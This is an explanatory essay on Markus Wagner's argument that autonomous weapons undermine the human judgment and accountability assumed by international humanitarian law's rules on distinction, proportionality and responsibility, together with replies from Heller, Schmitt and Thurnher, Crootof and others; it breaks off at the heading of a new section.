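# Markus Wagner's argument that autonomous weapons dehumanize international humanitarian law

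## The article and the rules of war it starts from

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight, including whom and what they may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept in doing so. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. In *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*, a 54-page article in the Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law, the law professor Markus Wagner (2014) examines whether a military could use such weapons and still obey IHL. He argues that the rules on attack depend on human judgment and on a human being who answers for it, and that autonomous weapons would remove that judgment and make it hard to find a person who is accountable. He concludes that, with the technology of the time, a military could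 use them lawfully in only a very narrow set of situations.

"Dehumanization" here means removing human judgment and responsibility from decisions that IHL assumes people make. Wagner makes this legal argument in one of the article's three main parts. In the other two, he gives ethical reasons against the weapons and argues that they would make it politically easier to start or prolong a war. He recommends that states hold back fully autonomous systems until they have dealt with all three sets of concerns.

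Wagner taught at the University of Miami from 2009 to 2016. When the article came out, the university's *Professor Markus Wagner Publishes Article on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) listed his recent subjects as autonomous weaponry and the intersection of trade and investment law. He is now a professor at the University of Wollongong in Australia, and his staff profile there, *Professor Markus Wagner*, lists international economic law first. He studied law at Giessen and Stanford, served as legal counsel to Germany's mission to the United Nations, and clerked for Aharon Barak, then president of the Supreme Court of Israel.

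The Vanderbilt repository's suggested citation for the article wrongly gives the journal as the Vanderbilt Law Review and the year as 2021, though the volume (47) and first page (1371) are right.

### From "humanization" to "dehumanization"

Wagner opens with Theodor Meron, a former president of the UN tribunal that tried crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Wagner's title reverses that of Meron's well-known essay *The Humanization of Humanitarian Law* (2000), which described how human rights and the principles of humanity had been changing the law of war. Older treaties were bargains between states. The Hague Convention of 1907, for example, applied only if every belligerent had joined it, so one that had not could release all the others from its terms. In *How international humanitarian law develops*, Meron looks back on the essay and describes the decline of such clauses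 and of reprisals (breaking the law in answer to the enemy's breach), and a general shift from the interests of states to the rights of individuals. He credits Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks in wars between states, with a major part in protecting civilians.

Meron concluded in 2000 that human rights values alone could temper the harshness of the law of war only as far as the existing framework of that law and the values of society allowed. Wagner traces Meron's hope to the creation of international criminal tribunals in the 1990s and contrasts it with the many conflicts since then, the rise of "asymmetric warfare" and the spread of weapons operated from thousands of miles away. Meron expressly left the regulation of weapons out of his essay, so Wagner is not answering a claim Meron made about them.

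The two titles are not exact opposites either, because Meron's "humanization" is about the law becoming more humane toward the people it protects, while Wagner's "dehumanization" is about the people who apply it. A weapon that chose its own targets and killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do would further humanization in Meron's sense but would clearly be dehumanization in Wagner's. The play on words hides this possibility, and much of the later disagreement depends on it.

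Others were also using the word "dehumanization" at the time. A February 2015 conference in Frankfurt an der Oder was titled "Dehumanization of Warfare". Its report, *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung* (Singer and Neugebauer, 2015), uses the term for any means of fighting that reduces human control, including cyber operations, and cites an earlier conference version of Wagner's work.

That version was one of several. In early 2011 Wagner gave a talk at Oxford, *The Battlefield from Afar*, on whether independently operating systems are compatible with the laws of armed conflict. His article "Taking Humans Out of the Loop" followed the same year in the Journal of Law, Information and Science. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two US military lawyers who became prominent in the debate, cite it in *Out of the Loop* among the early works on the legality of autonomous weapons. In 2012 Wagner presented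 the argument to the American Society of International Law as *Beyond the Drone Debate*, on a panel called "Humanizing Conflict". That April he also presented it at the We Robot conference in Miami. The programme page (We Robot, 2012) lists it under the later article's main title, with a different subtitle.

The fullest of these forerunners is a book chapter, *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (Wagner 2012), which works through the two main rules on attack and raises the question of who would be responsible but doesn't try to settle it. The 2014 article adds a section on criminal responsibility and the parts on ethics and politics. Wagner is also slightly more cautious in the article. In the chapter, he writes that autonomy "changes the assumptions" on which IHL rests, and that the law confines autonomous weapons so tightly "as to render them useless". In the article, he writes that autonomy has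 "the potential to change" those assumptions, and he leaves room for some narrow lawful use. The difference is small, since the chapter also allows for attacks on remote targets with few civilians nearby, but the later wording is easier to defend.

### Three classes of weapon

Wagner divides unmanned weapons into three classes, much as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did in a 2011 report. A person steers a remotely operated system, such as the MQ-9 Reaper drone, and decides whether and how it attacks. With an automated system, such as a sentry gun, nobody makes that decision at the moment of firing. The gun uses data that people supplied beforehand to detect the kind of threat it was built to counter, and it fires on certain cues. An autonomous system needs no human input during its deployment or immediately before it, and can identify and engage targets "without being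 programmed to target a specific object", as Wagner puts it. Its software determines which targets to attack, when and how. Wagner wrote in 2012 that nobody had yet used such a weapon in combat.

Only autonomous systems fully raise the problem Wagner describes. In a Reaper strike, an operator has looked at the target and can answer for the decision. The people who set up the sentry gun chose its location and cues and could predict what it would do, although Wagner concedes that such cues already raise questions about telling civilians from fighters. When the software chooses the target, he argues, no person has judged the particular attack, and perhaps no person could have foreseen it. The classes describe ways of operating more than types of machine, and according to a note in *Beyond the Drone Debate*, a single autonomous weapon system can run in any of the three modes.

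Most writers now define autonomous weapons differently. Bode and Huelss, two scholars of international relations, use a common definition of AWS as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that brought "killer robots" to wide attention, used nearly the same words for what it called fully autonomous weapons, and reported predictions that they were 20 to 30 years away. It also sorted weapons by the human's role: in the loop, where a person gives the order to fire; on the loop, where a person can override the weapon; and out of the loop. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) still uses these terms. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* notes that no definition is generally agreed. Present-day drones fall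 outside the ICRC's definition because people still do the targeting.

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on how they are defined. Many warships carry a Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends the ship against incoming threats. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, it can acquire targets and automatically engage those that match a preset threat profile. Navies have used it for years, and it is an autonomous weapon under the common definition because it selects and engages targets. Under Wagner's scheme it is automated rather than autonomous, because people set the profile in advance and know what will trigger it. The lawful use of such guns therefore does not refute his argument.

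Wagner's own boundary is not sharp, though. Nobody programs a sentry gun to hit one specific object either. It fires at whatever presents the right cues, so the "specific object" test cannot separate it from an autonomous weapon. Predictability can, and Wagner comes close to saying so in the 2014 article. He writes that a fully predictable system is "arguably not autonomous" in the proper sense, which he takes to be the sense used in the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons. This makes the class coherent. But if unpredictability is part of what "autonomous" means, then some of the difficulty in holding anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does follows from the definition, and it need not apply to every weapon that others call autonomous.

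### The rules on attack

Wagner tests autonomous weapons against the rules in Additional Protocol I. The protocol binds the states that have joined it, but its two central rules, distinction and proportionality, are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Both rules are in tension with military necessity, an army's claim that it may do what winning requires.

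Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to count as a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An ammunition depot meets the first condition by its nature and a mountain pass by its location. "Purpose" refers to intended future use and "use" to how the enemy is using the object now. A school can become a military objective when troops move in and stop being one when they leave. Bridges and power networks, which often serve both civilians and soldiers,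 are the most disputed.

Anyone who is not a combatant is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities. Soldiers are also protected if they are in the enemy's power, are defenceless through wounds, sickness or shipwreck, or have clearly shown that they want to surrender, according to *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's article on new weapons. Where there is doubt, article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian, and article 52(3) does the same for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

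An attack on a lawful target may kill civilians nearby without violating distinction, but proportionality limits how many deaths an attacker may accept. The idea is centuries old, but no binding treaty of wide scope spelled it out until the Protocol of 1977, whose drafters avoided the word "proportionality". Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian death, injury or damage which would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The Protocol does not define "excessive" or provide a unit for comparing civilian lives with a military gain such as a captured hill.

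Article 57 turns these prohibitions into duties of care. Its second paragraph requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Attacks that may affect civilians require effective warning unless circumstances do not permit.

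In an invented case, an enemy crew is firing a mortar from the yard of a brickworks, across the lane from two occupied houses, and an officer considers an air strike. The officer must first apply the principle of distinction. The crew are combatants, and the mortar is a military objective by its nature. The brickworks began as a civilian object and may have become a military objective through use, but only if destroying it would bring a definite advantage, which is doubtful when the crew can move the mortar down the road. The families in the houses are civilians, and no military advantage would permit an attack aimed at them. A brickworker who passes shells to the crew can be attacked while he is doing it. Another man is walking towards the yard with something long on his shoulder, perhaps a pipe. If his status is still in doubt after the feasible checks, the officer must treat him as a civilian.

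After determining that the mortar and its crew are a lawful target, the officer considers proportionality. A large bomb would probably kill six people in the houses. If the mortar is firing an occasional round at an empty road, six deaths look excessive. If it is about to fire on two hundred soldiers crossing a river, many commanders would not consider the same six deaths excessive. The judgment therefore depends on the wider battle as well as on what a camera above the yard can show. The officer must also ask whether a smaller bomb or a later attack would achieve the same result with less harm. If children run into the yard once the aircraft is in the air, someone must reassess the attack and cancel it if the expected harm has become excessive.

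Article 36 applies long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers of a rifle can leave it to the soldier to judge whether a pipe on someone's shoulder is a weapon. If a weapon selects its own targets, the reviewers must find out how its software will handle such cases.

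## Wagner's case on distinction, proportionality and responsibility

Wagner doubts that software could pass such a review for most of the places where armies now fight. His reasoning in the 2012 chapter comes down to four steps:

1. The rules on attack require qualitative judgments. Whether a man is taking part in the fighting, or whether six deaths are excessive, depends on the circumstances and on how much weight each of them deserves.
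2. Computers are good at quantitative work such as measuring and matching, and much worse at weighing many unlike factors in a changing situation.
3. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes the judgment at the moment of attack. Programmers have to make it beforehand, for situations they can only imagine.
4. A military can therefore use such a weapon lawfully only where there is almost nothing to judge, which means against remote targets with hardly any chance of civilians nearby.

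Wagner argues that autonomous weapons differ from drones because judgment shifts to the programming stage. The designers of an autonomous weapon have to supply the drone operator's judgment "in an anticipatory fashion". They also have to ensure that the software can follow every change in orders during a war. Armies issue their own rules of engagement, which may be stricter than IHL, and in Afghanistan foreign forces changed their conduct considerably after the Afghan government protested against strikes on civilian sites.

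### Tanks, people and the kirpan

A computer can recognize a tank fairly easily because a tank has a known shape and size. Wagner describes existing weapons that compare a target with stored characteristics and attack once enough of them match, and he expected this method to become accurate enough for certain kinds of target in the near future. It works less well for objects that are military only because of how the enemy is using them, such as a school occupied by troops, because the building's shape doesn't change.

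People are harder still to identify as targets. When fighters wear no uniform, an attacker has to judge by conduct whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. In the 2014 article, Wagner concedes that humans also find this difficult, but he doubts that the analysis is "amenable to easily programmable quantitative assessments at this time". The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), quotes the sentence alongside critics who argue that machines cannot read people's intentions. Wagner's claim is more careful, since he writes about context in general and limits the claim to the technology of the day.

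The 2012 chapter gives several examples of people who could be mistaken for combatants. Insurgents may force a child to carry weapons, and from the air the child may look like a combatant. A man with a rifle may be hunting or protecting himself. Wagner uses the rifle example to criticize a 2006 proposal by John Canning, who wanted autonomous weapons to attack only the enemy's weapons and never people. Wagner thinks this would reduce the danger somewhat, but attacking the rifle could still harm the person holding it.

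His longest example is a search in a village whose inhabitants carry the kirpan, a ceremonial Sikh dagger from a few inches to three feet long, for religious reasons only. Soldiers have received a mistaken tip that insurgents are hiding in one of the homes. As the soldiers are about to enter the compound, some boys wearing kirpans chase a ball towards the gate. Their father realizes what could happen, screams at them to stay away, in a language the soldiers don't understand, and runs to protect them. Wagner adapted the scene from one by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, who write on robots in war.

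Wagner expected that a soldier would see two children chasing a ball and a frightened parent, while a machine might register two armed figures approaching fast and a third running up in an agitated state. To avoid that error, the machine would have to distinguish a religious symbol from a weapon and a father's fear from a threat. Wagner thought these abilities were far beyond the robotics of 2012.

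The law in this scene is easy. Neither the boys nor their father are taking part in hostilities, and anyone who is unsure about them must presume that they are civilians. The only difficulty is seeing what is going on, so the scene is evidence about what machines could perceive in 2012 but weak evidence on whether the rule is hard to program. Wagner also requires that the software abort an attack when it is uncertain. A weapon that did this would spare the boys, provided that its software registered any uncertainty. The danger comes from a system that detects two blades and a fast approach and returns a high confidence score. Wagner gives no evidence of how real soldiers behave at such a gate, relying instead on what "one would expect" of a human being.

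### What counts as excessive

Wagner thinks proportionality may be even harder to program than distinction. One reason is that the difficulty remains even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose an autonomous aircraft is circling over the brickworks in the earlier example and its sensors have correctly found six people in the two houses. The software still has to determine whether six deaths would be excessive, and the Protocol has no formula for that. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal conceded in 2000 that one "cannot easily assess the value of innocent human lives" against the capture of a military objective. Some lawyers say the harm must be clearly disproportionate before an attack is unlawful. Wagner answers that the text of the Protocol does not support this reading and that it would not solve the problem, because a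 programmer would then need a formula for "clearly".

The proportionality test depends on what a commander expects, because the commander has to decide before the results are known. An engineer therefore can't derive a rule from the death tolls of past strikes without also knowing what each commander expected to happen and hoped to gain.

A programmer also could not have known that two hundred soldiers would be crossing a river within range of this mortar on this day, or judged what destroying the mortar would be worth. The software would need a general method for valuing targets. In Wagner's breakdown, it would have to select a target, estimate the effect of each available weapon, and check whether another weapon would achieve the same goal with less suffering. Then it would have to put a value on the military gain, set an acceptable level of civilian loss, and weigh one against the other.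 Where important information is missing, Wagner would have the weapon abort its mission or request human input. However, a weapon that relies on human input for an attack is no longer autonomous for that attack.

Wagner thinks it obvious that experienced commanders share no single set of proportionality assessments that programmers could copy. Commanders reach different conclusions, and a human rights lawyer would certainly disagree with them. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued in 1979 for an objective standard. Critics of the subjective reading had complained that it allows abusive justifications that nobody can disprove. Wagner grants that an objective standard may have been desirable but does not find one in the wording of Article 51.

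He illustrates the problem with a story from the writer P. W. Singer. A general in his office watched two hours of video of a compound on another continent. Insurgents were going in and out, openly carrying weapons, and there were civilians inside. The general ordered the compound destroyed. He reasoned that the civilians should have known from the insurgents' presence that the place was now a legitimate target.

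Wagner calls this way of applying the law debatable "at the very least". Staying in a house that insurgents visit is not direct participation in hostilities, so the civilians' expected deaths still count in the proportionality assessment, whatever they should have known. Wagner asks whose analysis programmers should turn into code if a general with two hours to think can reason like this. If they coded the general's view, it would be repeated in every weapon that ran the program, while coding a human rights lawyer's view might give the army a weapon that hardly ever fired.

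It is a good question, but the story is a problem for Wagner too, because the human judgment he wants to keep in the decision is what went wrong. A government's lawyers could at least examine a coded rule before anyone used it, whereas the general explained his reasoning after the fact.

### Useless, or lawful in a few places

The word "useless" in the introduction to the 2012 chapter is stronger than the chapter's argument supports. By the end, Wagner describes autonomous weapons as ineffective "for the large majority of operations", and his exception for remote targets requires only that the military be certain of the circumstances when the mission begins. Weapons usable under that exception would still be useful to a navy preparing to fight on the open ocean. In the 2014 article, Wagner says his narrower conclusion holds "given current technology".

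The qualification about technology makes the conclusion depend on what machines can do, but not every step of the argument depends on that. The claim that the rules require qualitative judgment is about law, and someone who doubts it has to argue from the Protocol. The most dated part of the argument is the technical claim that computers are good at matching but bad at judging context. Wagner had in mind software that compared targets with stored shapes. Heller cites research from 2020 which found that machines could recognize objects as well as people.

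The shift to the programming stage follows from what "autonomous" means, so better machines would not undo it. A very capable weapon might assess the scene at the moment of attack, but a person still would not. That matters legally only if IHL requires a person to make the assessment at that time, and Wagner mostly assumes it does.

Wagner was not consistent about how long his conclusion would hold. In 2012 he tied it to "this stage of technological development" but added that, because proportionality is qualitative, it might remain true beyond the foreseeable future. A better reason to expect it to last, which he mentions in passing, is that states still disagree, after many years of discussion, about what the elements of proportionality mean. More computing power will not produce a correct answer when states have never agreed on one. Human commanders don't have that answer either, so the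 law allows them limited discretion. It is still an open legal question whether the law could allow the same discretion to the people who write the software.

### Who answers for a machine

In the 2014 article's section on criminal responsibility, Wagner writes that for most of history courts punished the people at the front and almost never the superiors who had designed the system in which they acted. The Nuremberg and Tokyo trials changed this somewhat. He fears that autonomous weapons will again make it harder to hold planners responsible, who will be further from the fighting and have less influence over it. Militaries also expect one team of operators to supervise a large force of vehicles, partly to save money, so an operator may have no time to check what each vehicle is about to do. It becomes harder to say who is responsible as the weapon acts more independently.

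Wagner leaves aside malfunctions and tampering, which can affect any weapon. A weapon that contravened specific directions would be illegal to use in the first place. He is concerned with a system that runs as its code dictates and still does what would be a war crime, although nobody could have foreseen that result from the code. One of his examples fits this concern poorly. He imagines a weapon that fires on soldiers too badly wounded to fight, and suggests that someone may have programmed it to do so because guarding them cost too much or because the killing would frighten onlookers. That case leaves no gap in responsibility, since the programmer acted on purpose.

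Wagner first considers holding the weapon itself responsible and rejects the idea. Criminal guilt in most legal systems requires moral agency, which a weapon lacks, and the threat of punishment cannot deter a machine. A military could switch off the offending unit, but every other unit with the same code would have the same fault, and switching off the whole fleet would probably cost too much.

The programmer is a more realistic candidate. If there was no criminal intent, Wagner says, a prosecutor would have to prove negligence. But an autonomous weapon makes discretionary decisions in a changing battle space, and its designers may be unable to predict them all. Pieces of code with different origins may interact in unexpected ways, or the same code may respond differently to data from different sensors. He thinks a conviction would be difficult, and possible only if the system does not learn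 from its past behaviour or its designers were careless in supervising the development of its decision-making.

International criminal law makes prosecution harder than this suggests. Heller notes that the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally limits direct responsibility to people who acted with intent and knowledge, while recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law. A merely negligent programmer would not be guilty of a war crime under either standard.

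Wagner considers the officers who set the parameters for an engagement a "natural starting point" for assigning responsibility, because autonomous weapons are military tools. A US Department of Defense directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care". Wagner calls this approach laudable but finds that it does not clearly address the unpredictability of fully autonomous systems. An officer who sent one into a crowded town knowing that it would hit civilians would be easy to convict, but one who took every precaution and was surprised by the result would lack the state of mind that the crime requires.

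That leaves the commander, who can be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Heller reports that nearly all scholars agree the doctrine does not apply when the subordinate is a machine. It does apply when the subordinate is the human operator, but if the operator lacked criminal intent, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, so the commander is not guilty either.

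Wagner calls the result "organized irresponsibility", in which many people take part in building and deploying the weapon but none of them answers for what it does. To avoid this, he wants states to determine before any deployment who can be held responsible and under what circumstances. He also warns that if responsibility becomes too diluted, the law may deter people much less, both from unlawful attacks and from going to war at all.

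### Soldiers make mistakes too

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes do things that nobody foresaw and for which no one is criminally responsible. He denies that this is a reason to prohibit them, because the same gap in responsibility exists when a soldier makes an honest mistake. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he mistook it for an enemy tank is not guilty of a war crime, nor is one who kills a small child because he mistook a stuffed animal for a grenade. An honest belief rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness, even when the belief was grossly negligent. For Heller, the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

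He also argues that having many people involved does not help the guilty escape, as long as one of them knew enough. In one of his examples, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but the programmer knew from testing the software that it confused the two. The programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting a war crime. A prosecutor who cannot name the culprit can still pursue the commander, because the Yugoslav tribunal held in *Orić* that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

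Heller directs this reply at critics in general and does not mention Wagner's treatment of responsibility. The reply defeats the simple argument that autonomous weapons are unacceptable because some deaths would go unpunished, since the law already tolerates such deaths. It is less effective against Wagner's concern with human judgment. If a soldier shoots at an ambulance, investigators can ask him what he saw and why he fired, and decide whether to believe him. If a weapon selects the ambulance, there may be nobody who judged that attack. A court might acquit everyone in both cases, but only in the first could a person explain the decision. Heller's comparison also does not make it unreasonable for Wagner to demand that states assign responsibility in advance.

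Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody can say whether machines would make more of them. She agrees with Heller that the law already has an accountability gap for mistakes but sees no reason to accept it as permanent. She expects prosecutions to focus more on failures of supervision and on whether people could have foreseen the risk, which would cover some of the officers and programmers whom a requirement of direct intent excludes.

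Bo also describes the opposite danger, that courts will blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the control. Something similar could happen to a soldier who approves targets that software has chosen. A source told +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that marks people as targets, often spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under Wagner's classification, because a person makes the final decision. He wrote in 2012 that with remotely operated systems the line of responsibility "remains clear". There is someone to prosecute, but that person may have exercised very little of the judgment that Wagner wants to protect.

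## Do the rules need human judgment? Objections and replies

Most of Wagner's critics accept that the machines of the 2010s could not weigh a military gain against civilian deaths as a commander does, but they deny that the law requires a machine to do it.

### What an attacker has to know about a person

A common argument against autonomous weapons is that an attacker must understand what other people intend, and that machines cannot do this. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli rejected this argument in 2014. In passages that Heller quotes, he argues that a person becomes a target because of their status or "the objective impression resulting from their conduct". No soldier knows what an enemy is thinking, and the law does not require soldiers to find out.

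Heller goes through the categories one at a time. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, so the attacker only has to recognize the uniform. The Protocol also protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and this protection depends on what he expresses, even though the rule mentions intention. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol lists the usual signs: soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, a ship's crew lowers its flag, and a pilot waggles the wings. A soldier who has privately decided to give up but keeps aiming his rifle is still a target. If he puts up his hands, the enemy may not shoot him even if they suspect a trick.

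The ICRC takes the same approach to civilians who join the fighting. Under its 2009 guidance, whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities depends on "the objective purpose of the act", regardless of the person's state of mind. The brickworker who passes shells to the mortar crew is therefore taking part whether he acts from conviction or from fear of the crew.

The kirpan scene is a harder test. Human Rights Watch uses a similar one, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller treats it mainly as a problem of object recognition. If the guns are visibly toys, the soldier may not fire, whatever the children want to do to him. That answer doesn't work for the kirpan, which is a real blade. Identifying every dagger correctly would still not show whether the boys were charging at the soldiers or chasing a ball. Sassòli is right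 that the difference is visible in what the boys do, so nobody has to look into their minds, but the attacker still has to recognize that they are playing a game.

Heller notes that software can translate foreign languages quickly, so the machine might understand the father in Wagner's scene better than the soldiers do. A translation of what he screams would be good evidence that this was not an attack. The soldiers don't know his language and would have to guess from his face and voice.

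Heller concedes that some cases need human understanding. If the toy guns look real and the mother shouts nothing to explain the situation, he thinks a human would understand her fear better than a machine and would certainly be better at recognizing that the children are playing. He argues that a target's intentions are irrelevant in most combat, but that depends on the war. Cases like this are rare when two uniformed armies fight in open country, and much more common in the wars against insurgents that Wagner had in mind. Wagner also wrote about context in general, not only intentions, so Heller's objection narrows Wagner's case on distinction but doesn't defeat it.

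### Deciding before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher answer Wagner by name in *Out of the Loop*. They quote the 2012 conference version of his argument, which says that armies could use autonomous weapons only "in the rarest of circumstances". They count him among those who conclude that such weapons as a class cannot comply with the law, a stronger claim than he made. They agree with him that machines are unlikely to make subjective evaluations "for the foreseeable future". They think people will still make those evaluations, but earlier.

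Schmitt and Thurnher describe how an autonomous weapon could apply the proportionality rule. Militaries already have a method for estimating civilian deaths, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Software could run that calculation, but it could not easily determine the military value of destroying the target. A person would therefore set a limit on civilian deaths in advance for each kind of target. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the weapon's estimate exceeded the limit, it would break off the attack or ask an operator for instructions.

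The weapon would also have a threshold for doubt about whether someone is a lawful target. A small body, which suggests a child, would lower the probability that the person is a combatant, and seeing the person fire a weapon would raise it. Schmitt and Thurnher compare these thresholds to rules of engagement and expect armies to set them more strictly than the law requires.

They see the commander's order to launch as the decisive moment. The commander has to know what the weapon can do and how it is set, and then judge whether it will act lawfully in that particular place. The legal test is whether that decision was reasonable. In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) went as far as to say that even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful, because a commander could use it against tanks in a remote desert,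 or on the high seas far from shipping routes.

Rebecca Crootof makes a similar argument in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). She was answering Sebastian Wuschka, who had argued on the same blog that autonomous systems can never be trusted with proportionality assessments and that using them would therefore always be illegal. Crootof agrees that machines can't make the assessment but replies that they don't have to, because they are weapons and not commanders. Her example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for and destroys enemy radars. The person who launches it doesn't know which radars it will hit, but does know that it will attack only radars, within a certain area and for a limited time. That is enough to judge beforehand whether the expected harm would be excessive. As a general rule, Crootof would not allow long unsupervised missions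 or missions in unknown territory.

Rieke Arendt, in a reply to both of them (2015), denies that the Harpy is autonomous, because it fires at the first radar it finds and has no discretion to choose a later one. She considers a weapon autonomous only if it has some such discretion, in which case at least part of the duty to take precautions passes from the commander to the weapon. Nobody has found a way to quantify the final weighing of civilian lives against military advantage, so she concludes that a truly autonomous weapon may carry out only attacks that are unlikely to harm civilians.

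Crootof is more convincing about who has the duty, since the Protocol binds states and the people who fight for them, and a court cannot hold a missile to a standard of care. But her position leads to much the same result as Arendt's. A commander can only judge attacks he can roughly foresee. The more discretion the weapon has, the less he can foresee, and the fewer places he could reasonably launch it.

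Both positions are close to Wagner's. He had already allowed for attacks on remote targets with hardly any civilians nearby, which covers Schmitt's examples of the desert and the high seas, and he would probably class the Harpy as automated. The disagreement is about places where some civilians are present. Schmitt and Thurnher would let a weapon kill a civilian to destroy a tank if a person had approved that limit beforehand. Wagner doubts that anyone can set such limits before knowing the circumstances.

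The mortar in the brickworks shows how a preset limit can fail. Suppose the commander sets the limit at six deaths because two hundred soldiers are about to cross the river within the mortar's range. The weapon loses its radio link after takeoff, and by the time it arrives, the soldiers are safely across and the mortar is firing at an empty road. Six deaths are now excessive but still within the limit, so the weapon attacks. A pilot who had heard that the soldiers were across would have had to turn back. A limit of zero would have spared the families, but it would also have made the weapon useless when the soldiers needed it.

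Schmitt and Thurnher recognize this danger. They write that the longer a weapon operates after a person last set it, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it. Remote adjustment would help as long as the link worked. Their argument is therefore strongest for short missions, in which little can change between the order and the explosion. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a town for hours, which is closer to what Wagner meant by an autonomous weapon.

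Wood (2025) defends a similar position on distinction in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He argues that the principle regulates how people use weapons, so the possibility of a mistake does not make a weapon unlawful. For example, an anti-tank weapon might confuse heavy construction vehicles with tanks. Whether a commander may use it near a building site depends on how important the tanks are, how many civilians the weapon is likely to hit, and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.

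Wood adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded enemy screaming and may have to recognize that the man can no longer fight. A helicopter crew often can't know this, and the law does not require them to. By this standard, an autonomous weapon need not detect everything an infantryman would. The standard could excuse the use of weapons that detect very little if the Protocol did not also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Schmitt and Thurnher take that to mean using every sensor that would help, and sometimes sending another aircraft to look first.

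### How well soldiers judge

Even if machines make mistakes, soldiers may make more. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), published several years before Wagner's article, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers because they would feel no fear or anger. He proposed software that would block any attack that violated coded versions of the rules.

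A robot also does not need to protect itself. Schmitt and Thurnher adopt Arkin's idea that it could hold its fire until someone shot at it, or even sacrifice itself to reveal that a person is a combatant. At the gate in the kirpan scene, a robot on its own could let the boys run into it, while a frightened soldier might not wait that long. A robot guarding soldiers would lose some of this advantage because waiting would put them at risk.

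In the 2014 article, Wagner also asks whether autonomous weapons can have compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky cite that discussion in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) for the view that a weapon without compassion inflicts harm in a morally deficient way. Heller replies that anyone who counts the lives compassion saves must also count the civilians soldiers kill when they feel none.

Heller's main evidence comes from psychology. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and thinks calmly. So he changes the scene with the toy guns. The soldier is now a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die, and the children are fifteen years old. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake, and he cites experiments in support:

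- In a Norwegian study of military cadets who had gone without sleep, 59 percent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Police officers had to decide quickly whether suspects were armed or surrendering. When the researchers made them anxious, their wrong answers almost doubled, to nearly 20 percent.
- American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
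- Experienced naval officers who assessed approaching aircraft in a simulation showed the same biases as trainees, which suggests that training does not remove them.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Schmitt and Thurnher recount that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In Kabul in 2021, American drone operators expected a suicide attack from a car of a certain make and model. They found such a car and ignored signs that it was civilian, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

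This evidence counts against Wagner's expectation that soldiers would judge the kirpan scene correctly, but it does not show that machines would do better. One of the four experiments tested police officers rather than soldiers, and none took place in combat. The Vincennes incident is a good example of a computer being right when people were wrong. But the mistake in Kabul would be easy to build into a weapon. If its designers programmed it to look for that make and model, it would attack the same car even though it feels no fear or fatigue.

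### What machines can recognize

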